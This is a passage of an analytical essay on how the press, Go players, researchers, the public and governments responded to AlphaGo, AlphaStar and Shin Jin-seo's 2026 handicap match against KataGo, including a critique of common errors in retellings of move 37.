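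Minocher objects that the contrast relies too much on the companies' own presentation. AlphaGo also needed a lot of hardware, Minocher argues, and it was hardly transparent to Go players, since DeepMind never released it. Much of the press also still wrote about man against machine. The coverage supports this last objection. Korean headlines celebrated game four as a victory for humans, and a year later the report carried by Martin described Ke as trying to "salvage some pride for humanity". Bory is probably right about the message DeepMind wanted to send, but the press only partly adopted it.

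Both IBM and Google had to justify spending large sums on a board game. Minocher describes how IBM pointed to future uses of Deep Blue in developing drugs, identifying DNA and managing nuclear arsenals. After the Seoul match, Google wrote about climate change and disease diagnosis. Both companies thus gave a win importance beyond the game by presenting it as a sample of later work.

Minocher takes the term "spectacular intelligence" from an earlier study of the Deep Blue match. It means intelligence that an audience attributes to something because it performed successfully in public. The idea fits the Seoul match quite well, since most viewers could not judge the moves and had to rely on the result and the commentators' faces. It fits the professionals less well, because they could study the moves themselves.

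A content analysis of Chinese and American news found that Chinese outlets were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening. The researchers attributed this to culture and to different understandings of Go, but the cause is harder to establish than the difference, because the two countries' media also differ in ownership and government control.

Minocher studied how Go players responded to AlphaGo, because studies of news coverage can give the impression that they simply watched. The study drew on more than 800 posts from 2016 to 2020 on Reddit's Go forum, along with the American Go Association's newsletters and DeepMind's own publications. The players questioned DeepMind's account of AlphaGo, worked out their own, and supported Leela Zero as an alternative that anyone could use. Most of the forum's members were North American, however, so the study offers little evidence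 about players in Korea, China or Japan, where most professionals live.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of how the press covered AlphaStar, so any claim about how journalists usually framed those matches rests on individual articles.

### The documentary

Many people now know the match from *AlphaGo*, a 90-minute film directed by Greg Kohs. It premiered at the Tribeca Film Festival in 2017, and the full film has been free on YouTube since 13 March 2020, according to Google's description there. A list of AI teaching material recommends the film for high school and above, describing it in much the same words as Google.

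The film turns a lopsided result into a story about the loser. The Verge's 2017 review, *How will we face being defeated by machines?*, identifies the film's central question as "What can we learn from losing?" In the closing scenes, Lee says he has found the reason he plays Go. *Going to School on AlphaGo*, published on Patheos, describes him as coming out of the match inspired and with a stronger sense of purpose. That is a fair reading of the film, but the film stops in 2017. Lee retired in November 2019, and when the film went up on YouTube four months later, it still had its hopeful ending.

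Film editing can also make a technical claim more persuasive. *Remaking Intelligence?* (Sormani, 2022) goes through one early scene shot by shot. The scene shows Hassabis lecturing at Oxford about an older DeepMind program that learned Breakout, an Atari game where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a bouncing ball. The film first introduces Hassabis as a child chess prodigy who went on to found DeepMind. Hassabis then announces videos of the program, and the film cuts to a man in the audience listening closely. After 300 games, the program plays about as well as any human. Then it does what Hassabis calls an "amazing thing" and digs a tunnel through the wall. The audience laughs, and Hassabis talks about the potential for general AI.

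Sormani points out that this is how people break news to each other in conversation. One person announces something, the other responds, the first gives details, and they agree on what to make of it. In the film, the lecture audience gives the responses, and viewers at home can't ask natural questions such as how the program does in other games or how the film-makers chose these clips. Sormani concludes that the editing encourages people to accept the demonstration without questioning it. This close reading of about twenty shots shows how the scene works, but Sormani did not test how viewers responded to it.

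A second study, *Interfacing AlphaGo* (Sormani, 2023), examines the live broadcast of move 37. AlphaGo's output was a pair of coordinates. A person had to put the stone on the board, a camera had to show it, and the commentators had to react, which they did with an "ooh". Sormani argues that the press needed this human work before it could report on a superhuman intelligence, and then left the work out of its reports.

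The same team later made *The Thinking Game*, which follows DeepMind over five years and includes its work on protein structures. Google put it on YouTube for free in November 2025, for the fifth anniversary of the protein program AlphaFold. Nobody seems to have made a feature film about AlphaStar alone.

### What changes when people retell move 37

The game record, the broadcast and the match reports establish most of the facts about move 37, but popular retellings often get some of them wrong. DevPulse's *Move 37*, a long blog post, contains many common errors and several unusual ones. *The move that taught a machine to dream*, an illustrated web page, explains AlphaGo's search quite well but puts the stone in the wrong place. Three other retellings each change a detail or two: The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017), the dramatic account on the website Neuron Makers,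 and Media and the Machine's film list *The 10 Best AI Documentaries*.

| Detail | What happened | What the retelling has |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the stone | P10, on the fifth line from the right edge | K10, the centre of the board (*The move that taught a machine to dream*) |
| Colours | AlphaGo played Black | AlphaGo played White (DevPulse) |
| State of the match | Game two, with AlphaGo leading 1–0 | Game two, after Lee had won the first (DevPulse); apparently game three (The World of Chinese) |
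| "1 in 10,000" | Estimated chance that a human would play the move | AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning (DevPulse) |
| "I thought it was a mistake" | Redmond's fellow commentator | Redmond (DevPulse, *The move that taught a machine to dream*; similar in Neuron Makers) |
| "It's not a human move" | Fan Hui | A DeepMind developer (Media and the Machine) |
| Lee's break | Before he saw the move | After he saw it, for 15 minutes (DevPulse) |

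Some of these are ordinary slips, such as the swapped colours, which make the story no better or worse. The wrong coordinate for AlphaGo's most admired move is also a slip, since the same web page correctly describes the move as a shoulder hit on the fifth line, and K10 is on the tenth. By coincidence, K10 is where AlphaGo made its best-known mistake, its reply to Lee's wedge in game four. DevPulse also contradicts itself by reporting that Lee won games one and four, which would make the final score 3–2, while giving the correct score of 4–1.

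The mistaken version of the 1-in-10,000 figure, which treats it as AlphaGo's chance of winning, is more serious. AlphaGo was set to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20 percent, so at 0.01 percent it would have resigned instead of playing move 37. DevPulse adds that even AlphaGo thought the move strange "based on human games", so the writer had evidently seen the right explanation and combined it with the wrong one.

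Even careful retellings can get this wrong. *The move that taught a machine to dream* explains in its main text that the number came from a network trained on human games, but its closing summary calls it "AlphaGo's probability of Move 37". A reader who sees only the summary will think AlphaGo nearly didn't play the move. The research paper *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports the figure correctly but says AlphaGo's unusual style probably came from learning through self-play "with little or no reliance" on human games. That description fits AlphaGo Zero rather than the program that played Lee.

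Retellings also tend to round the one-in-ten-thousand probability of a human playing move 37 down to zero. Chaudhari (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Was Move 37*, recalls a move "that no human would've ever played" from a recent viewing of the film, and dates the film to 2016.

Redmond called move 37 very surprising, and the other commentator laughed and said he had thought it was a mistake. As a participant in *What was so great about Move 37* explains, Go broadcasts usually pair an expert with someone who asks the simple questions, and the remark came from the person in the second role. Retellings attribute it to Redmond, a 9-dan professional, which makes it far more impressive. Redmond did doubt what he saw, but he suspected an error in relaying the move, not a blunder by AlphaGo. The claim that everyone thought it was a blunder is even less accurate.

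Lee went out to smoke before the move and found the stone when he came back, as Neuron Makers reports. Accounts in which he leaves after the move make it look as if he had to get away from the board. Minocher, drawing on Sormani's video analysis, notes that several academic studies also get the timing wrong. DevPulse has apparently reported the long time he spent thinking about his reply as a 15-minute break.

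Retellings of the match sometimes make gradual events sound sudden. In DevPulse's account, the commentators realised within twenty moves that move 37 was genius, and it had set up a framework "50 moves deep". Later analysis did not find the move so decisive. DevPulse also reports that in game four AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning fell from 70 to 30 percent "in a single move" when Lee played his wedge, but the estimate stayed high for several more moves. According to the post's title, AlphaGo made Lee quit, and according to its text, move 37 haunted him for the rest of his career. Lee retired more than three and a half years after the match, and the explanation DevPulse quotes is about AI in general and doesn't mention the move.

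A handful of websites is too few to show how common each error is. But nearly all the errors that change the meaning make the move seem stranger, the experts more wrong or Lee more shaken. None of the retellings mentions that KataGo rates several other moves about as highly.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo shows the same process at an early stage, while the original reports are still easy to compare. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, played a best-of-three against the program at a television studio in Seoul. He took Black and a two-stone handicap in every game.

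| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The handicap was public before the match. The headline of a Korean preview from 1 July, 이 (2026), *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, begins with words that roughly mean "I challenge with two stones". The prize was 250 million won including playing fees, plus a Genesis car, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報.

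Shin also had a time advantage that Lee did not have in 2016. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours of main time and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo's 145 moves in game two therefore took at most 48 minutes. The game lasted about four hours and 50 minutes, so Shin must have used roughly four hours.

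The Guangzhou report values the two stones at about 17 points, and the Hong Kong report gives Shin a lead of 18.5 points and a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of game three. Such percentages normally apply when both sides play as well as the program does. Shin had lost game one from the same starting handicap, so the 99 percent figure was not a forecast for a human player.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how the two sides played after the handicap. If Shin started 18.5 points ahead and won by 4.5 and 11.5, KataGo gained

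18.5 − 4.5 = 14 points in game two, and

18.5 − 11.5 = 7 points in game three.

KataGo therefore outscored Shin even in the games he won. The estimate may exaggerate the difference a little, because a player with a large lead gives up points for safety, as AlphaGo did when it was ahead. Shin did plan to play safe, and in game two he chose an opening with a long, fixed sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Even so, he said afterwards that at one point he thought he would lose. He had hoped to win all three games, but after the first he thought even one win would be difficult.

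If two stones made the sides exactly equal, Shin would win at least two of three games half the time. The score is therefore consistent with a gap of about two stones between the best human and KataGo under these conditions, though three games are too few to measure it precisely. Shin played strongly, and the handicap shows how far the programs had come since Lee played AlphaGo without one.

The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo covered all three games, but its headlines and summaries did not always mention the handicap. For the first game, 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, compared Shin's defeat with Lee's ten years earlier and left out the handicap stones. The summary called the match the first symbolic contest between human and AI in the ten years since Lee, which omits Ke Jie. After game two, 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, mentioned the two stones in both headline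 and summary. The summary called Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, although with a handicap.

The headline and summary after the final game again left out the stones. The headline, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026), puns on Shin's family name, which sounds like the Korean word for "god", so it can mean either "Shin's move" or "divine move". The summary presented his comeback as a new demonstration of human potential ten years after the "AlphaGo shock".

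Leaving out the handicap made the human side look better both times. It hid that the world's best player had lost game one despite starting with two extra stones, and it made his win in game three look like a win on equal terms.

By September the story had reached the English-language gaming press. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published on 5 September 2026, does not mention the handicap in its headline or opening paragraph. The opening calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo and dates the win to 21 July, but he had already won a game two days earlier. More importantly, Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot many times without handicap stones by using the cyclic attack. The claim is true only with the qualifications in the earlier Korean summary, which limited it to an official game and mentioned the stones. PC Gamer credited its information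 to The Korea Economic Daily, whose Korean short name, Hankyung, was part of the match's official title.

A reader who reads only such a headline will conclude that humans have caught up with Go programs again. To prevent this misreading, the Guangzhou report noted that Lee and Ke had played without a handicap and that people are still clearly weaker than the programs.

### "Move 37" as a general phrase

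While the match was still going on, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* called move 37 "the P10 move". Coordinates are precise, but they mean little to people who do not play Go. People can understand the name "Move 37" without knowing the board, and they now use it without mentioning the particular game, the opponent or even Go. The number also appears in the name of DeepMind's headquarters, Platform 37.

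Writers do not all mean the same thing when they cite the move. Looking back in 2025, Chaudhari treats it as the moment when AI became a new kind of intelligence that people would have to deal with, well before ChatGPT. That claim is about how the move felt to an audience, so it would hold even if the move had been only average.

DevPulse uses the phrase to make a claim about science, calling move 37 "a preview" of machines that discover what people have missed for thousands of years. It overstates the similarity between AlphaGo and AlphaFold by attributing AlphaFold's protein structures to the same combination of neural networks, search and self-play. AlphaFold 2 was a major scientific success, but it learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out by experiment, and it neither played against itself nor searched through moves and replies.

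*The move that taught a machine to dream* makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It presents the methods behind the move as more important than the move itself, and traces ideas such as learned evaluation and guided search into later work on matrix multiplication, protein folding and chip design. The protein example has the same problem as DevPulse's, but AlphaTensor, DeepMind's program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices, did turn the problem into a game and search it with a trained network.

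The phrase "move 37" needs care when people apply it to a result in mathematics or science. Nobody can prove that the move was the best on the board, so its reputation depends on the opinions of experts, the evaluations of stronger programs and AlphaGo's win. A mathematical proof is correct or not, however surprising it is, and researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with experimental results. Calling such a result a "move 37" can tell people that it was unexpected, but they still have to check whether it is right and whether it matters.

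## How experts, publics and governments responded

The Seoul match caused alarm in South Korea, and the government announced a large AI research programme two days after the last game. Nothing comparable seems to have followed AlphaStar's wins. Surprise probably explains part of the difference, but it depends on what people expected, and later accounts often overstate how definite those expectations were.

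### Expectations before the Seoul match

Lee expected to win easily. In February 2016 he told reporters he was confident of a 5–0 score, or 4–1 at worst, and had taken only five minutes to accept the challenge. He assumed DeepMind had improved AlphaGo since October, but he thought four or five months were too short for it to reach his level. He did worry that DeepMind might claim victory if he lost even one game. In *8 years later*, an essay for Google's blog, Lee recalled that he had thought of the match as "a casual experiment" until it became public and he saw how big it was.

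Others were less sure. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* contains several predictions from late January 2016, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist whose program Chinook solved draughts in 2007, said he would put his money on Lee. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who had quickly learned to play very well but lacked experience. He also pointed out that Deep Blue started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took another eight years to beat the world chess champion. But he thought AlphaGo might well catch up with the best players within a year or two.

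Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance of winning. Professionals judging from the October games had given AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance per game. She had heard more about the program than most players, which may explain the difference. David Silver said he had not bet on AlphaGo but his team would be "very disappointed" to lose.

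Opinions changed quickly once play began. Ke Jie first said he could beat AlphaGo. After three games he thought he would very likely lose, but he regained his confidence when Lee won the fourth.

*Social networks and inference about unknown events* (Bae, Cha and colleagues, 2017) found a similar shift among 63 undergraduates at Seoul National University. Before the match, the students rated Lee's prospects on a six-point scale, from losing every game to winning every game. They then predicted each game on a form sent to their phones. Even the students with low expectations of Lee mostly picked him to win game one. After he lost it, most students in both the low- and high-expectation groups leaned towards AlphaGo.

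The grouping helps explain the low group's faith in Lee. Bae and colleagues put only students who expected Lee to win most or all of the games in the high group, so the low group included students who expected him to win narrowly. The sample is too small and too unusual to represent South Korea, but it suggests that one game was enough to change many people's forecasts.

### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

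Many accounts say that AlphaGo arrived ten years sooner than experts had expected. Minocher, for example, cites the 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo for this claim, so it comes from the program's developers. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, also said in 2016 that experts had thought a win over a top professional was ten years away.

The claim has some independent support. Toby Manning of the British Go Association told *Nature* that Go players had expected computers to reach professional level in "another 10 years or so". According to other press reports from 2016, most experts had expected it to take at least five years, and some at least ten. These accounts rely on recollections and the views of selected people. Nobody seems to have surveyed a large group of experts before AlphaGo appeared, and a later survey cannot recover what they would have answered.

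AlphaGo probably was early, since every account of earlier opinion points the same way, but "a decade" was never a measured consensus.

The claim also conflates AlphaGo's win over Fan with its win over Lee. Manning was talking about professional level, which AlphaGo reached in October 2015 when it beat Fan. By the time it played Lee, well-informed people had already changed their forecasts. Schaeffer thought a year or two might be enough, and the Future of Life Institute (2016) published an expert comment on 28 January saying that superhuman Go now seemed "within reach". By these forecasts, the win in March came a year or two early at most. It was a much greater surprise to Lee and to the professionals who had judged AlphaGo only by its October games.

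Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned whether AlphaGo's result was ahead of the trend. Earlier Go programs had come from small teams with modest hardware, and a forecast based on their progress would miss what a large company could do with more people, data and computing power. AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the old trend, but it is not clear that it was ahead of a trend that allowed for the extra investment, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends carefully. This is a good explanation of why experts were surprised, though to avoid the mistake they would have had to predict the investment too.

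Researchers drew different lessons from the surprise. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought it showed that AI was progressing faster than even many experts had expected. Because AlphaGo combined existing methods, she suggested, general AI might need fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that faster progress made the question of long-term control more urgent. Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Blue, concluded that board games were "more or less done" as a test for AI.

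### Forecasts for StarCraft

Researchers' expectations for StarCraft are better documented. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, soon after the Seoul match. Each respondent answered a random selection of questions, so 24 of them estimated when AI would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time. Their median answer was six years, or about mid-2022.

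The experts surveyed in 2016 were very uncertain about this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which compares their answers with those from a 2019 survey, gives one summary with a 25 percent chance by mid-2020 and a 75 percent chance by early 2027. Another summary in the paper puts those two points in 2018 and 2033. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. These logically equivalent questions produced different answers, so the researchers averaged them. Given this variation and a sample of only 24 respondents, a difference of a year or two means little.

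In August 2017, David Churchill estimated that a program would need another five years to beat a human at StarCraft. He added that AlphaGo had beaten expectations. AlphaStar defeated the professionals TLO and MaNa 16 months later, so if Churchill meant professional players, his estimate was more than three years too long. MaNa said afterwards that he had not expected the AI to be so good.

It is harder to say whether AlphaStar beat the researchers' forecast. They were asked about the best players, and AlphaStar never played a match against a world champion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey, describes the same milestone but adds that the program receives only "a video of the screen". If the 2016 respondents assumed this too, AlphaStar would not have met the condition even if it had beaten a champion, because it received a list of units instead of an image.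 By mid-2022, nobody had run the test that the researchers had been asked to forecast.

Grace and colleagues also asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. By the survey's rough figures, AlphaGo had played 2,000 times as many games as Lee. The median answer from 42 respondents was 17.6 years, or around the start of 2034. Only a few months after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, these researchers thought that learning Go as efficiently as a person was much further away than winning at StarCraft.

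### How many people watched

About 60 million people in China watched game one of the Seoul match through the internet companies Tencent and LeTV, whose commentators included Gu Li and Ke Jie. DeepMind's English stream averaged 80,000 viewers for that game and peaked at about 100,000 near the end. The Chinese and English figures are not directly comparable, because the Chinese figure apparently includes everyone the broadcasts reached, while the English peak includes only people watching at the same moment. Korean and Japanese channels also showed the match live.

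*AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol post-mortem* (2023), a blog post from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, gives a larger total that is harder to check, "reportedly over 100 million viewers". This is plausible if the Chinese figure is right, but it could be either the number of different people who watched or the sum of the audiences for five games, which would count many people several times.

There appears to be no audience count for AlphaStar's January 2019 broadcast to compare with these figures. The ladder games had no live audience in the usual sense, because AlphaStar played them anonymously. Search data would allow a somewhat fairer comparison, since one company would measure interest in both matches the same way. But Google's data would miss most people in China, where the government blocks its search engine, and therefore much of AlphaGo's audience.

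Other signs of attention are a poor measure of its size but help show who was interested. The Seoul match reached the front page of The New York Times, and the journal *Science* named it a runner-up for its 2016 Breakthrough of the Year. Gizmodo, citing The Korea Herald, reported that adults and children were crowding into Go schools after the match. Ian Sample of The Guardian called AlphaStar a "landmark achievement" in October 2019, and *Nature* published the research on both programs. Specialists and science journalists noticed AlphaStar, but there is no sign of a similar rush among people who had never followed StarCraft.

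### Did the match change opinions about AI?

People can be very excited by a match and still hold much the same views about AI a year later. In *Us vs. Them*, the best-known study of reactions in South Korea, Oh and colleagues (2017) interviewed 22 people about their views as they followed the match. The interviewees tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being, and feared that it might one day threaten human existence. Oh and colleagues describe the relationship between people and AI in these interviews as confrontational.

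The interviews suggest that many viewers saw AlphaGo as more than a tool for playing Go. But 22 interviews cannot show how common the fear was, or whether it outlasted the match. Watching a national hero play against a machine may also have encouraged people to think in terms of two sides. The same Gizmodo article mentions a more hopeful reaction, a Korea Herald editorial that urged the country to pursue AI because it would soon help with important real-world problems.

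The match had a lasting effect on how Koreans talk about AI. *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) examines the phrase "AlphaGo shock" together with "the Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular name for the economic changes that people expect from AI and related technologies. According to Maeng, the defeat caused unprecedented interest because people had long thought human superiority at Go was safe. Korean newspapers were still using "AlphaGo shock" in 2026, which shows that people remember the match but not necessarily that they still feel the shock.

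In China, the mood was tense again when AlphaGo played Ke Jie in May 2017. The World of Chinese describes heavy pressure from the press and apocalyptic predictions on social media. Social media is a poor guide to general opinion, though, since people with strong feelings post more. In one game, the commentator Nie Weiping declared after 38 moves that AlphaGo had won.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz selected over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to rate how optimistic each one was and mark any specific hopes and fears. Coverage of AI rose sharply from 2009. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned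 a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s.

The data end within about three months of the Seoul match, too soon to show a lasting effect. They are still useful as a baseline. Interest in AI and fear of losing control of it had both been growing for years before AlphaGo played Lee, so if either kept rising after 2016, the match was not necessarily the cause. The measure of specific fears is also fairly rough. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if even one of the three raters marked it, and when they checked this method on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong.

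In their data, "chess" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles from 1995 to 1999, the period of Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, but it doesn't appear in their selection for any later period. The selection is partial, so this is only a hint that interest in a game fades within a few years of a famous match.

There is good evidence of strong interest and some fear during the AlphaGo match, and of a phrase that stayed in use afterwards, but not of a lasting change in what people believed about AI. To show such a change, researchers would have to compare answers to the same question from similar groups of people before the match and well after it, and none of these studies does that.

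### Government plans

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won (about $863 million) in AI research over five years. The timing leaves little doubt that the match influenced the announcement, but officials probably had parts of the programme ready, since two days is too short to design it from scratch. The sum may also have included money that the government had already planned to spend. AlphaGo's victory therefore better explains when the government made its promise, and perhaps how much it promised, than why it was interested in AI at all.

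In July 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

The Chinese government had begun promoting AI before AlphaGo played Lee, which counts against the simple account that China's interest in AI began with AlphaGo. In July 2015, eight months before the Seoul match, the State Council named AI as one of eleven priority areas in its "Internet Plus" policy, a programme to spread digital technology through the economy. Chinese ministries issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016. The national strategy followed Ke's defeat by only two months, which would have been very little time to prepare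 it. The match against Lee was early enough that it could have influenced the strategy.

The comparison with Sputnik may still hold in another way. The United States was already preparing its own satellite before the Soviet launch, and the launch made that work more urgent and brought it much more money. AlphaGo may have had a similar effect in China by giving officials who already favoured AI a dramatic example that the public and other politicians had seen. Judging how much difference this made would require records of the government's own discussions.

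No government seems to have announced a research programme because of AlphaStar. The closest thing to a policy debate concerned possible military uses, since StarCraft players command armies with incomplete information. In October 2019 the computer scientist Noel Sharkey predicted disapprovingly that military analysts would be "eyeing" AlphaStar's strategies for battlefield planning. Silver rejected the idea, saying one might as well claim military uses for a chess program. DeepMind suggested uses in robots, self-driving cars and virtual assistants.

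Neither Sharkey's prediction nor Silver's denial is evidence of what armed forces did. Silver's comparison is a little too convenient, because StarCraft, with its scouting, supplies and hidden forces, is plainly closer to war than chess is. However, AlphaStar learned from millions of games in an exact copy of the world it would compete in, and no army has an exact copy of a real war to train in. A military might have learned something from the training method, but it could not have used the program itself.

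### Lee after the match

After his third defeat, Lee apologised for misjudging AlphaGo and feeling powerless, and said the loss was his own and "not a defeat of mankind". He also said robots would never understand the beauty of Go as humans do. After game five he told reporters that he never wanted to play such a match again.

Ken Jennings, who had lost to IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, wrote in Slate that he expected Lee to eventually accept a place in the history of thinking machines, as Jennings and Kasparov had. Lee's later remarks suggest that he found this hard. When he retired in November 2019, he said that even if he became the best player, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". In a New York Times interview, carried in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said that losing to AI had in a sense meant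 that "my entire world was collapsing". He said he had retired because he could no longer enjoy the game.

His explanation deserves to be taken seriously, but his career was already changing before AlphaGo. In February 2013 he had announced that he planned to retire within three years and move to the United States to promote Go. If he had kept to this plan, he would have stopped at about the time of the Seoul match. Instead he played professionally for more than three further years. His results over this period do not show a collapse:

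| Year | Games played | Games won | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 93 | 54 | 58% |
| 2014 | 84 | 59 | 70% |
| 2015 | 80 | 53 | 66% |
| 2016 | 75 | 48 | 64% |
| 2017 | 42 | 29 | 69% |
| 2018 | 89 | 53 | 60% |

Lee won 166 of 257 games (64.6 percent) in the three full years before the match, and 82 of 131 (62.6 percent) in the two full years after it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and his opponents may not have been equally strong in the two periods. The figures fit Lee's account of why he stopped, which is about what being the best still meant, because a player can keep winning and still lose the sense that the game is worth playing. They fit much less well with popular stories in which one defeat broke him as a player.

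A month after announcing his retirement, Lee played three games against HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN Entertainment. He won the first with a two-stone handicap, lost the second without one, and lost the third with two stones again. In 2025 he competed in the second season of the Korean game show *The Devil's Plan*. By September 2026 he sounded more hopeful about Go and spoke of a return to a human style of play.

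### Why AlphaGo drew the larger response

AlphaStar achieved less than AlphaGo, which explains some of the difference in how people reacted. AlphaGo beat two of the world's best players in announced matches, while AlphaStar lost the one game it played before a live audience. Even people with no preference between the games had reason to react more strongly to AlphaGo.

Russell, who had found AlphaGo's progress faster than expected, thought that DeepMind had needed much StarCraft-specific work for the 2018 wins and that more general methods could not yet handle the game. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that the 2019 result brought techniques like AlphaStar's any closer to working outside games.

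AlphaGo also had the advantage of being first. Go was the famous board game that computers could not yet play at the highest level, and no other board game could take its place once AlphaGo had won. By 2019 programs had also beaten professionals at poker, which made another victory over human players less surprising. But the Korean coverage of Shin's match against KataGo in 2026 suggests that people had not tired of every contest between humans and machines. Readers may still care about a player they admire even if they have lost interest in hearing that AI has mastered another game.

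Go's standing in East Asia clearly mattered. Tens of millions of people there play it, and international matches had carried national pride long before computers played well. Nie Weiping became a hero in China through a series of team matches against Japan in the 1980s. But culture is not a complete explanation, because StarCraft also had a large following in South Korea, where television channels had broadcast professional games for years. AlphaStar played in private against TLO, who is German, and MaNa, who is Polish. Nobody arranged a public match in Seoul against a Korean StarCraft champion, which would have been a much better test of whether the game itself made the difference.

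Go matches are also easier to retell than StarCraft II matches. This helps explain why move 37 became famous, but it explains the government's response less well, because officials in Seoul could see that Lee had lost without understanding the move.

Within days of the broadcast, critics questioned whether AlphaStar's first wins were fair, which gave people a reason to dismiss them. The response does not seem to have grown in October 2019, when DeepMind published results under much tighter limits, which suggests that doubts about fairness were not the main obstacle to a larger response. But those doubts may already have had a lasting effect, since by then the story was nine months old and the new result was a high rating instead of a dramatic victory.

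The most convincing explanation for the stronger response to AlphaGo is that it beat a national hero in his own country, at the last great board game that computers had not mastered. This fits the timing and source of the clearest government response, which came from South Korea within days. Neither factor applied to AlphaStar, which also lacked a comparable result, an easily told story and a first victory that critics accepted as fair. Because the two cases differ in all these ways at once, any ranking of the remaining causes is partly guesswork.
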